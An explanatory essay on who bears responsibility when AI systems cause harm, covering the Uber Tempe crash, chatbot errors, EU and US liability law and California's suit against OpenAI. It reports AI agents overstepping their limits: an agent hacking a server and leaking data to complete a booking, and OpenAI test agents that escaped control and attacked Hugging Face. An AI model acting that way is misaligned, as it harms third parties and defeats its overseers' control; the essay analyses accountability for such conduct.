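The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to say whose work caused a failure. In 1996 this mainly meant teams of programmers writing separate parts of a program that had to work with other companies' software and hardware. With a learned system, people also define the task, collect the data, choose a kind of model, train many versions, pick the best one and monitor it in use. A hospital's system for sorting patients may be built on another company's general-purpose model that was not designed for hospitals. If the system works badly for some patients, the fault could lie in the original training data or in a supplier's failure to check that the model suited the task. Cooper and colleagues think people can trace such harms, though doing so is technically difficult.

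Software agents involve even more parties. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* takes an example from a May 2026 discussion paper by a Singapore working group. A user tells an assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. One company built the model, another built the tools around it, and others run the platform and the servers. Each controlled part of what happened, and the model's developer may never have heard of the company whose server the agent hacked.

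The second barrier is the habit of excusing errors as bugs because every large program has some. The excuse is more plausible for learned systems, because some of their errors are statistically expected. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers should expect about 60 wrong answers in every 1,000 cases, and when one of these harms a patient, they can say that the system is performing as promised. If accuracy falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug. But people chose to accept 94% accuracy and decided whether a doctor would check the results. Those decisions can be careless even if nobody could have prevented the individual error.

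Developers can also blame chance, since changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably affect how well a tumour detector performs. This is a weak excuse too, because developers who know about the problem can train the model several times and compare the results.

A computer becomes a scapegoat when people blame it and stop looking for the person responsible. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The mistake is easier to make with learned systems, because companies describe them as intelligent and users readily see intentions in them. A company can also blame mathematics. When critics accused Northpointe of bias in its tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. The definitions do conflict, but someone still chose which one the tool would satisfy.

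Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, usually in terms that customers have to accept. Cooper and colleagues add that some suppliers of machine-learning systems cite trade secrets when they refuse to let independent auditors examine their products. Others blame users for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear or misleading. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature.

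### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

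An operator who gets the blame may deserve it. Judging this requires comparing what the operator could have done with what other people had already decided. This comparison is possible for the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle, because investigators reconstructed the events almost second by second.

### What the software registered in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

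The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal fault. The table is based on the car's software log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
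| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

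The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object, such as driving along a lane. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and started again. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it predicted that they would stay where they were. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk.

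The software planned a path around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and preventing a crash would have taken harder braking than Uber's settings allowed. Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second in such an emergency because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her to do so.

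When the second was up, the system still couldn't prevent the crash without exceeding its limits. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. That was 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Opacity explains little of this. The investigators didn't need to know why the classification kept changing, since anyone testing an experimental system should expect it to misclassify things. The misclassification was so dangerous because people at Uber had chosen rules that made the software discard its record of where Herzberg had been and then delayed braking.

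### What the operator could do and what Uber had decided

Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash. She would have had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment the software detected her, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting. But Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down toward it about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again with about 1 second left. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity.

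Vasquez therefore had more control than the operators Elish describes. But people are bad at supervising automated systems, and they get worse as the systems become more reliable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB calls the resulting inattention automation complacency and faults Uber for not guarding against it.

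Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warnings and automatic braking to switch off in self-driving mode, because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't handle commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

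About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings but still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore had good reason to know that operators were using their phones when it was relying on them more.

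After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on, installed cameras that detect inattention and stopped delaying the brakes. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The engineers knew by then which crash the software had to avoid, so the simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle others. But Uber could have made most of these changes earlier.

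### Who faced charges

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the Uber case to Yavapai County because Maricopa had once taken part in a public safety campaign with the company, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai prosecutor wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (KPBS, 2019). In the same letter, the prosecutor recommended that the police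 investigate Vasquez further, according to Shepardson and Somerville's *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, but nobody at Uber faced charges. ABC15 reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, after which the offence could become a misdemeanour.

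Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she could have stopped the car and she broke a rule meant to keep operators watching the road. But people at Uber had months to reconsider the single operator, the disabled brakes and the unwatched recordings, far longer than the few seconds she had to act. This doesn't show that any of them committed a crime. Perhaps no one person there made enough of those decisions to be guilty of one, which is the problem of many hands.

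### Blaming a chatbot, or nobody

Companies can also try to pass the blame to the machine. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. It wrongly told him that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. When Moffatt went to a small claims tribunal, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own mistakes. The Business Times reports that the tribunal found this argument remarkable and made Air Canada pay, because a chatbot is just one part of a company's website. The tribunal could decide this without finding out why the chatbot had given the wrong answer.

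New York City's chatbot for business owners, MyCity, gave much worse advice. It told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* Nobody at City Hall had written any of this, and no court ruled on who was responsible. The city was somewhat embarrassed, but a business owner who followed the advice would have risked breaking the law, and the workers could have lost tips or jobs.

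The fact that no person wrote the chatbot's advice is a poor excuse, because the city could have foreseen that a language model would sometimes get the law wrong. The city could have tested the chatbot on common questions about tips and dismissals before offering it to the public.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard would treat such a chatbot like a small dog, whose owner is responsible for what it does. They are more worried about dangerous agents that nobody can trace to an owner. Weinstock suggests that agents should carry a digital tag identifying their owner and what they are allowed to do. If an agent still can't be traced to a person, Weinstock would make the agent itself liable, as the law does with corporations.

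Making the agent itself liable is uncomfortably close to Air Canada's argument. A corporation usually has assets that its victims can claim, whereas an agent may have none. Weinstock proposes ways to compensate victims, including insurance pools funded by the industry. Without something like that, making the agent liable would only give the people responsible a legal way to shift blame onto it.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

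A contract can settle in advance who bears a loss. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article from the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Other clauses in the contract could limit that responsibility.

Such terms are partly reasonable. The customer chooses the agent's task and gives it passwords, and the provider may know nothing about either. But the customer usually can't examine the model or change how it was trained.

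Suppose a shop tells its agent to update some prices, and the agent deletes a supplier's records. As The Business Times notes, contracts bind only the people who signed them, so the supplier can still make a claim against the shop or the provider. But if the shop has to pay, the provider's terms may stop it from recovering the money, even if the fault was in the model. The shop would then be paying for a defect it had no way of finding, and the provider would have less reason to look for it.

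In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) call a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control a responsibility gap. They propose that designers identify these gaps while planning the software and specify who must be able to review or override the software's output. They tested the method mostly on students and not yet on industrial projects. It could help within one organisation, but it won't give a small customer the bargaining power to change a large provider's terms.

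### How people assign blame in experiments

Some scholars hope that AI systems that explain their decisions will make it easier to see which people are responsible for harm. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested whether explanations affect blame in three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI system had rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In one version the system gave no reason, in another it gave her lack of experience, and in a third it gave the fact that she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, from 0 to 6.

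The other two studies were about a hospital whose system wrongly classified a patient as non-critical. After an eight-hour wait, the patient either received medication or died. The explanations again varied, and some of the discriminatory ones in the third study were based on race.

Across the three studies, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, for the company or hospital using the system, but not for the system itself. The patient's death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital.

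How much people blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed. Participants who justified their ratings by pointing to the machine's role blamed it about 1.8 points more than the others, after adjusting for their other reasons. They also blamed the developer 0.3 points more, and blamed the user about as much as the others did. In these studies, then, people who blamed the machine more didn't blame the developer or user less, which offers some reassurance to those who worry about computers becoming scapegoats.

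The finding about explanations is narrow. "Taylor lacked experience" doesn't tell people whether the developer had tested the system or the company had checked its decisions, and those facts matter far more to who deserves blame. The stories also identified who had built the system and who was using it, which people often have to find out after a real accident. Lima and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake, so the effect may depend on what an explanation contains.

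Lima and colleagues also cite research on self-driving car crashes, which found that people held users more responsible when the car was partly autonomous and blamed developers more when it was fully autonomous. This suggests that a company that puts a supervisor in a self-driving car shifts some of the blame onto that person, whether or not anyone could do the job well.

### Unavoidable opacity and convenient secrecy

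Outsiders may not know why a system failed, either because nobody can work it out or because somebody is withholding the information. It may be impossible to explain why New York's chatbot answered as it did about the cheese. That can excuse the people responsible from blame for that answer, if they took proper care. But people at City Hall would know, or could look up, whether anyone tested the chatbot before its launch. Keeping that secret would protect whoever made the decision.

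One can separate the two by asking what an investigator with full access could still not learn. In Tempe, that investigator would have missed very little that mattered. Uber gave the NTSB its sensor data and video, and replayed the events before the crash at the investigators' request. Without those records, outsiders would have known that a car failed to stop and that its operator, Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, and they might reasonably have concluded that her inattention fully explained the crash.

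By contrast, Uber was at fault for not knowing what its operators were doing. Nobody was hiding anything from the company, which had the recordings but rarely watched them.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a published model, and an agent's logs may contain customers' private data. These reasons justify limiting access, but an independent auditor can examine the information in confidence. If a provider refuses such an audit and its terms make customers solely responsible, customers have to answer for failures that only the provider can investigate.

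## How courts decide when nobody can show why a system acted

Courts have to decide cases even when nobody can explain what happened. If neither side proves its version of events, the side with the burden of proof loses, and in most civil claims that is the injured person. Opacity therefore tends to favour whoever built or used the system. Legislators can change this by moving the burden or by giving the injured person less to prove.

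### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose Ruth, who has diabetes and kidney disease, uses a phone app that recommends insulin doses. The app feeds her medical details and the readings from her glucose sensor into a neural network. One night the app recommends 16 units, although her usual dose is about 6. She takes it, passes out and breaks her hip. The developer's log contains the sensor reading and the dose, but nobody can say why the network produced that number.

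In the United States, Ruth could sue the developer for negligence. Such a claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Ruth could also claim that the app was a defective product or came with inadequate warnings.

The duty and the injury are the easy parts to prove. The developer of a medical app clearly owes its users some care, and the hospital has records of the broken hip. A rejected job applicant would find it harder to prove an injury, and may never learn that there was anything to complain about.

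To prove carelessness, Ruth needs to know what people at the company did, such as how they tested the app and whether they ignored complaints. Those people know the answers, so the obstacle is mainly secrecy. To prove a defect, she has to show the app was less safe than it should have been. One bad dose may not be enough, because even a system that is right far more often than doctors will sometimes be wrong.

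Opacity hurts plaintiffs most when they have to prove causation. Suppose Ruth learns that the developer never tested the app on people with kidney disease. She still has to show that such tests would have prevented her injury, and the developer can reply that her kidneys may have had nothing to do with the dose. Without access to the model, she can only suspect that they did. An expert with access could delete the kidney disease from her file and run the model again. If the recommended dose fell to 6, Ruth would have good evidence of a connection, even though the expert still couldn't explain how the network had arrived at 16.

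Some civil claims and many crimes also require intent or another state of mind. Nobody at the company meant to hurt Ruth, and research into the network would not change that.

### Ruth's claim under three kinds of rule

Under ordinary fault rules, Ruth has to prove every part of her claim. A legislature could keep the requirement of fault but add a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the court accepts unless the other side disproves it. Or it could introduce strict liability, under which the developer could be liable even if it wasn't careless.

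| Rule | What Ruth has to prove | If the developer skipped the kidney tests | If the developer took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with the burden on Ruth | Carelessness, injury and the causal link between them | She wins only if she can show that the tests would have prevented the overdose | She loses |
| Fault, with causation presumed | Carelessness and injury | She wins unless the developer shows that the tests would have made no difference | She loses |
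| Liability without fault | A defect, injury and the causal link between them | She wins if she can prove the defect and the link | The same |

The law can also presume carelessness instead of causation, so the developer would have to show that it had tested the app properly. This would help Ruth if the company's records were poor or missing, but she would still have to show that inadequate testing caused her overdose.

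Even if Ruth doesn't have to prove fault, opacity is still a problem because she has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If her sensor gave a false reading, for example, the network may have worked as it should. A strict liability law would help her less than its name suggests if she had to prove all of this herself.

### The European Union's new product rules

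The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, combines liability without fault with several presumptions. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, but a substantial modification, including one from an AI system's continued learning, can make an older product count as new.

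The new directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, so it would cover Ruth's app. It treats the developer of an AI system as the manufacturer. It does not count information as a product, so it would not cover an e-book that printed the wrong insulin dose. Chatbots are harder to classify because they are software, but the harm may come from the information they give. Courts will probably have to decide whether the directive covers a chatbot's advice.

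Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Matthias had argued that it would be unjust to hold manufacturers responsible for the unpredictable actions of learning machines. The directive largely avoids that objection, because holding a company liable without fault doesn't imply that anyone there deserves blame.

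Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. April, the job applicant whom a biased hiring system ranked last, could not claim, and neither could the supplier whose business records a shop's agent deleted.

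### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9 of the directive, once Ruth has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Her hospital records and the log of the 16-unit dose would probably be enough evidence. The developer may have to compile new documents from its existing records, and the court can require it to present them in a form she can understand. The court can also limit who sees any trade secrets.

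The duty to compile existing evidence doesn't seem to include running new experiments. If so, Ruth might obtain the developer's test results but not a new run of the model with the kidney disease deleted, which could be the most informative evidence.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the injured person, but makes courts presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence as required.
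- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for instance by not keeping a log that the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, courts must also presume that the defect caused it.

The most important provision for opaque systems applies when those rules aren't enough. If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume them as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to explain which features of the system make it so.

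Ruth could point out that the dose was nearly three times her usual one and that a doctor would have considered it dangerous given her kidney disease. Those facts may show that a defect is likely without her having to explain anything about the network. The developer can rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that her sensor was faulty, but this will be hard if it can't explain the dose either. Under ordinary fault rules, the missing explanation would have hurt Ruth's case instead.

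### What developers can still argue

A developer is not liable under the directive if it proves that the defect could not be discovered even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone. A company therefore can't rely on its own ignorance. Countries may exclude this defence under certain conditions, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely.

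Opacity does not automatically give developers this defence, because discovering a defect is easier than explaining it. If a few hundred trial runs with kidney patients' records would have produced dangerous doses, the defect was discoverable, even if no researcher could have traced it through the network. The defence should help mainly with failures so rare or strange that no reasonable testing would have found them, though courts could be more generous to developers.

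Developers usually can't escape liability by proving that the fault appeared after the sale if it came from software they still control. They also can't use contract terms to limit what they owe an injured person. Providers that make business customers "solely responsible" for an agent's mistakes can still use those terms to decide who ends up paying, but not to reject a claim from someone in Ruth's position. If she was partly at fault, for instance because she ignored a clear warning, the court may reduce or refuse compensation.

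The directive also partly solves the problem of many hands. If a defective component makes a product dangerous, the product's manufacturer and the component's manufacturer can each be liable for the whole loss. Ruth could claim all of it from the app's developer, who would then have to argue with the model's supplier about sharing the cost.

### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until each country writes it into national law, and many countries will miss the December 9 deadline. Reed Smith reported in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve others had drafts. Germany, one of the twelve, published its law on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted 13 countries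 reporting no significant progress, including France and Spain. Ireland still hadn't published a draft as of December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

The national laws also differ. Finland and Sweden plan to let people use the presumption for complex cases without showing that their difficulties are "excessive". Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because it is meant to create the same level of protection everywhere.

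Germany's courts will be able to order disclosure from outsiders as well as from the company being sued. This could help if the developer of Ruth's app had built it on another company's model and knew little about how that company trained it. But outsiders may refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't create a presumption against the developer. The courts can appoint an expert to assess whether the most sensitive material, such as source code and training data, needs to stay confidential. During this procedure, the other side's lawyers may see the material, but their clients may not.

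The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. This approach roughly matches the middle row of the table, and it could have helped people whose losses the product rules exclude.

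The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Its stated reason was that member states were unlikely to agree. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries. The February announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have had some influence, but says the proposal was already in trouble.

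Without it, people with claims outside the product rules must rely on each country's ordinary law. In the UK, the new directive covers only Northern Ireland, but Britain may move in a similar direction. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Its final report is due in late 2027.

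### Blaming the machine in California

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, so most claims depend on state law. California passed AB 316 in October 2025. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the law bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out arguments like Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes.

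AB 316 does less for injured people than it may appear to, because defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. It doesn't create strict liability or any presumption. Ruth's developer couldn't argue in a Californian court that the network acted by itself, but it could still argue that Ruth hadn't proved more testing would have helped.

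American courts had already shown that they could hear such cases without deciding whether an AI is conscious or intended anything. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a 14-year-old boy who died after using a chatbot sued its makers. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let several claims go ahead, based on the product's design, its humanlike features and the foreseeability of harm. The court did not rule on whether the makers were liable.

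### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a community. It wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

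Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". His office argues that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's claims that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

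None of this requires the state to show why the agents attacked. A company that sets thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises can foresee that some may hack the wrong target, whatever the reason.

The state has to show that the danger was foreseeable. OpenAI can dispute this, because an attack can look predictable once everyone knows how it happened. Bonta says the July attack was one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK explains that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, and not all are confirmed cyberattacks. They would support the state's claim only if OpenAI knew or should have known about them before the attack.

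In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the state is singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But if the whole industry knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

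### Hacking that nobody intended

A criminal case over the same attack would be much harder. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission or intentionally damage one. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but only if the access that led to the damage was intentional. OpenAI says no human directed the attack. A prosecutor would have to find a person who intended it, or persuade a court to treat the agents' aims as the company's.

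In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is still a proposal. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers who failed to put reasonable safeguards in place would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Prosecutors could prove this from a company's test results and decisions, without knowing why the agent acted.

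The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. In MeriTalk's summary, "recklessly" could describe either the operator or the agent. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. That test is more workable, because deciding whether the agent itself was reckless might require an investigation like Anthropic's of Mythos 5, which took weeks and left some questions open.

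The part of the bill that covers developers is harsh for a criminal law. "Reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are close to the ordinary standard for negligence, and Murphy speaks of prison for the heads of companies. Someone who honestly but wrongly believed the safeguards were adequate might have to pay compensation under normal rules, but imprisoning them needs a stronger justification.

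### Proof by unequal outcomes

Discrimination law had a way to deal with opaque decisions before modern AI. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good reason can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate, and the evidence is mostly about outcomes.

Suppose screening software passes 100 of 1,000 applicants over 40 and 200 of 1,000 similarly qualified younger applicants. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The older applicants don't have to show which numbers in the model caused it. The defendant then generally has to justify the practice, for instance by showing that it selects for something the job requires. A company that can't say what its model responds to may struggle to do that.

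*Mobley v. Workday* is a test of this approach. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software. He and the other plaintiffs are suing Workday rather than the employers, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) points out. They allege that the software relies on proxies such as gaps in employment, which can disadvantage protected groups even if the system never uses race, age or disability. Workday denies this and says its technology evaluates only job qualifications.

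The court has allowed claims about race, age and disability to proceed. People who were at least 40 when they applied for jobs through Workday's platform after September 2020 had until March 7, 2026 to join the age claim. On June 22 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Morse (2026) reports in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* that a judge refused in July to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ended. The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminates.

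Outcomes are also hard to use as proof. The plaintiffs need records of many decisions, which Workday and its customers hold. They also have to compare similar applicants, which is difficult because different employers use the software to fill very different jobs. A gap in outcomes between groups doesn't show that Mobley himself would have got any of those jobs.

The method also works only when a system makes many comparable decisions. April could use it if the hiring system had ranked hundreds of Black women, and she wouldn't have to prove that Herbert, the manager who followed its advice, knew about the bias. Ruth knows of only one overdose, her own case. If other patients with kidney disease had also received dangerous doses, their records would help her, but she would probably need a disclosure order to find them.

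### Three proposals from 2026

Several scholars have suggested more general ways to find who is responsible. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers: its objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and its care afterwards. At each layer, he would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*.

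The deployment layer might be the most useful to Ruth. Suppose the developer could have added a simple rule that blocked any dose more than twice the patient's usual one. That rule would have stopped the 16 units no matter what caused the network to select them. Ruth could therefore prove that the lack of this rule caused her injury, although she couldn't prove the same about the missing kidney tests. Lawyers who focus on explaining the network may overlook an easier case about the safeguards around it.

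Hilbert accepts that his questions will often be hard to answer. Several companies may have shaped the system, the evidence may be inside a model that outsiders can't examine, later changes may alter its behaviour, and lawsuits take years. On evidence, he proposes a presumption that, when foreseeable harm occurs, would make companies show they had taken adequate care. On shared responsibility, he points to US law on hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for the whole cleanup if nobody can divide the harm.

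Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay of Stanford's CodeX centre address intent instead. They point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. In their proposal, as Mondaq's article describes it, a court would decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose by considering five factors:

- how far the system went beyond what a person had told it to do
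- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- where and with whom people used it.

The responsibility would still fall on people or organisations. "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target," they write.

The second factor is close to the functional sense of "intends", and it suits cases like Hugging Face, where agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. It adds little in Ruth's case, since an app that produces one number isn't persisting in anything. The fourth factor is harder to justify, because being unable to explain an act doesn't make it more likely to be intentional, and an inexplicable overdose looks more like a malfunction. Opacity may be a good reason to hold a company responsible for a system's conduct, but whether the system intended that conduct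 is a separate question.

The Harvard group that compared New York's chatbot to a small dog draws on medieval English animal law. According to Harvard Magazine, the group sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. Harmless systems with owners are Pomeranians. Dangerous systems with owners, such as software that prioritises emergency patients, are pit bulls and need stricter rules. Low-risk systems without a clear owner, such as an open model that thousands of people have modified, are foxes, which society mostly tolerates. Dangerous systems without an owner are wolves, and governments should keep them away from anything important.

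The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to pit bulls that had got out than to wolves, although the magazine presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario. They belonged to OpenAI, which identified them and disclosed what they had done. The difference affects who pays. If losing control of an agent were enough to turn it into a wolf, companies could most easily avoid responsibility for their worst failures of supervision.

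Hilbert's proposal would be the most useful to Ruth, because it focuses on decisions that people can investigate. Gervais and Nay's is better suited to laws that require intent. The Harvard scheme is mainly a guide for regulators, who can use it before harm occurs. It also has the clearest answer for systems that can't be traced to anyone.

### The case against liability without fault

Critics of strict liability argue that it punishes careful companies along with careless ones, makes products more expensive and discourages useful inventions. At a hearing in the German parliament in April 2026, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry said the government's draft went further than the European Union required and did too little to protect trade secrets. He warned that this could raise prices and make Germany a worse place to do business, according to Deutscher Bundestag's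 *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Parliament later added the expert procedure for confidential material, which meets part of his objection. In the United States, President Donald Trump has rejected further AI regulation, saying it could hold back American technology.

A more specific objection concerns systems that help more people than they harm. If a mammogram system finds cancers that doctors would have missed, its developer receives nothing extra from the patients the system saves, but might have to compensate those whose cancers it misses. The developer could then decide not to sell a system that would have saved lives.

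How serious this is depends on what counts as a defect. Under the European directive, an error doesn't by itself make a product defective, and a system that is much safer than the alternative may well provide the safety people are entitled to expect. But the directive allows especially high expectations for life-sustaining medical devices, and companies can't be sure how courts will apply those expectations to software.

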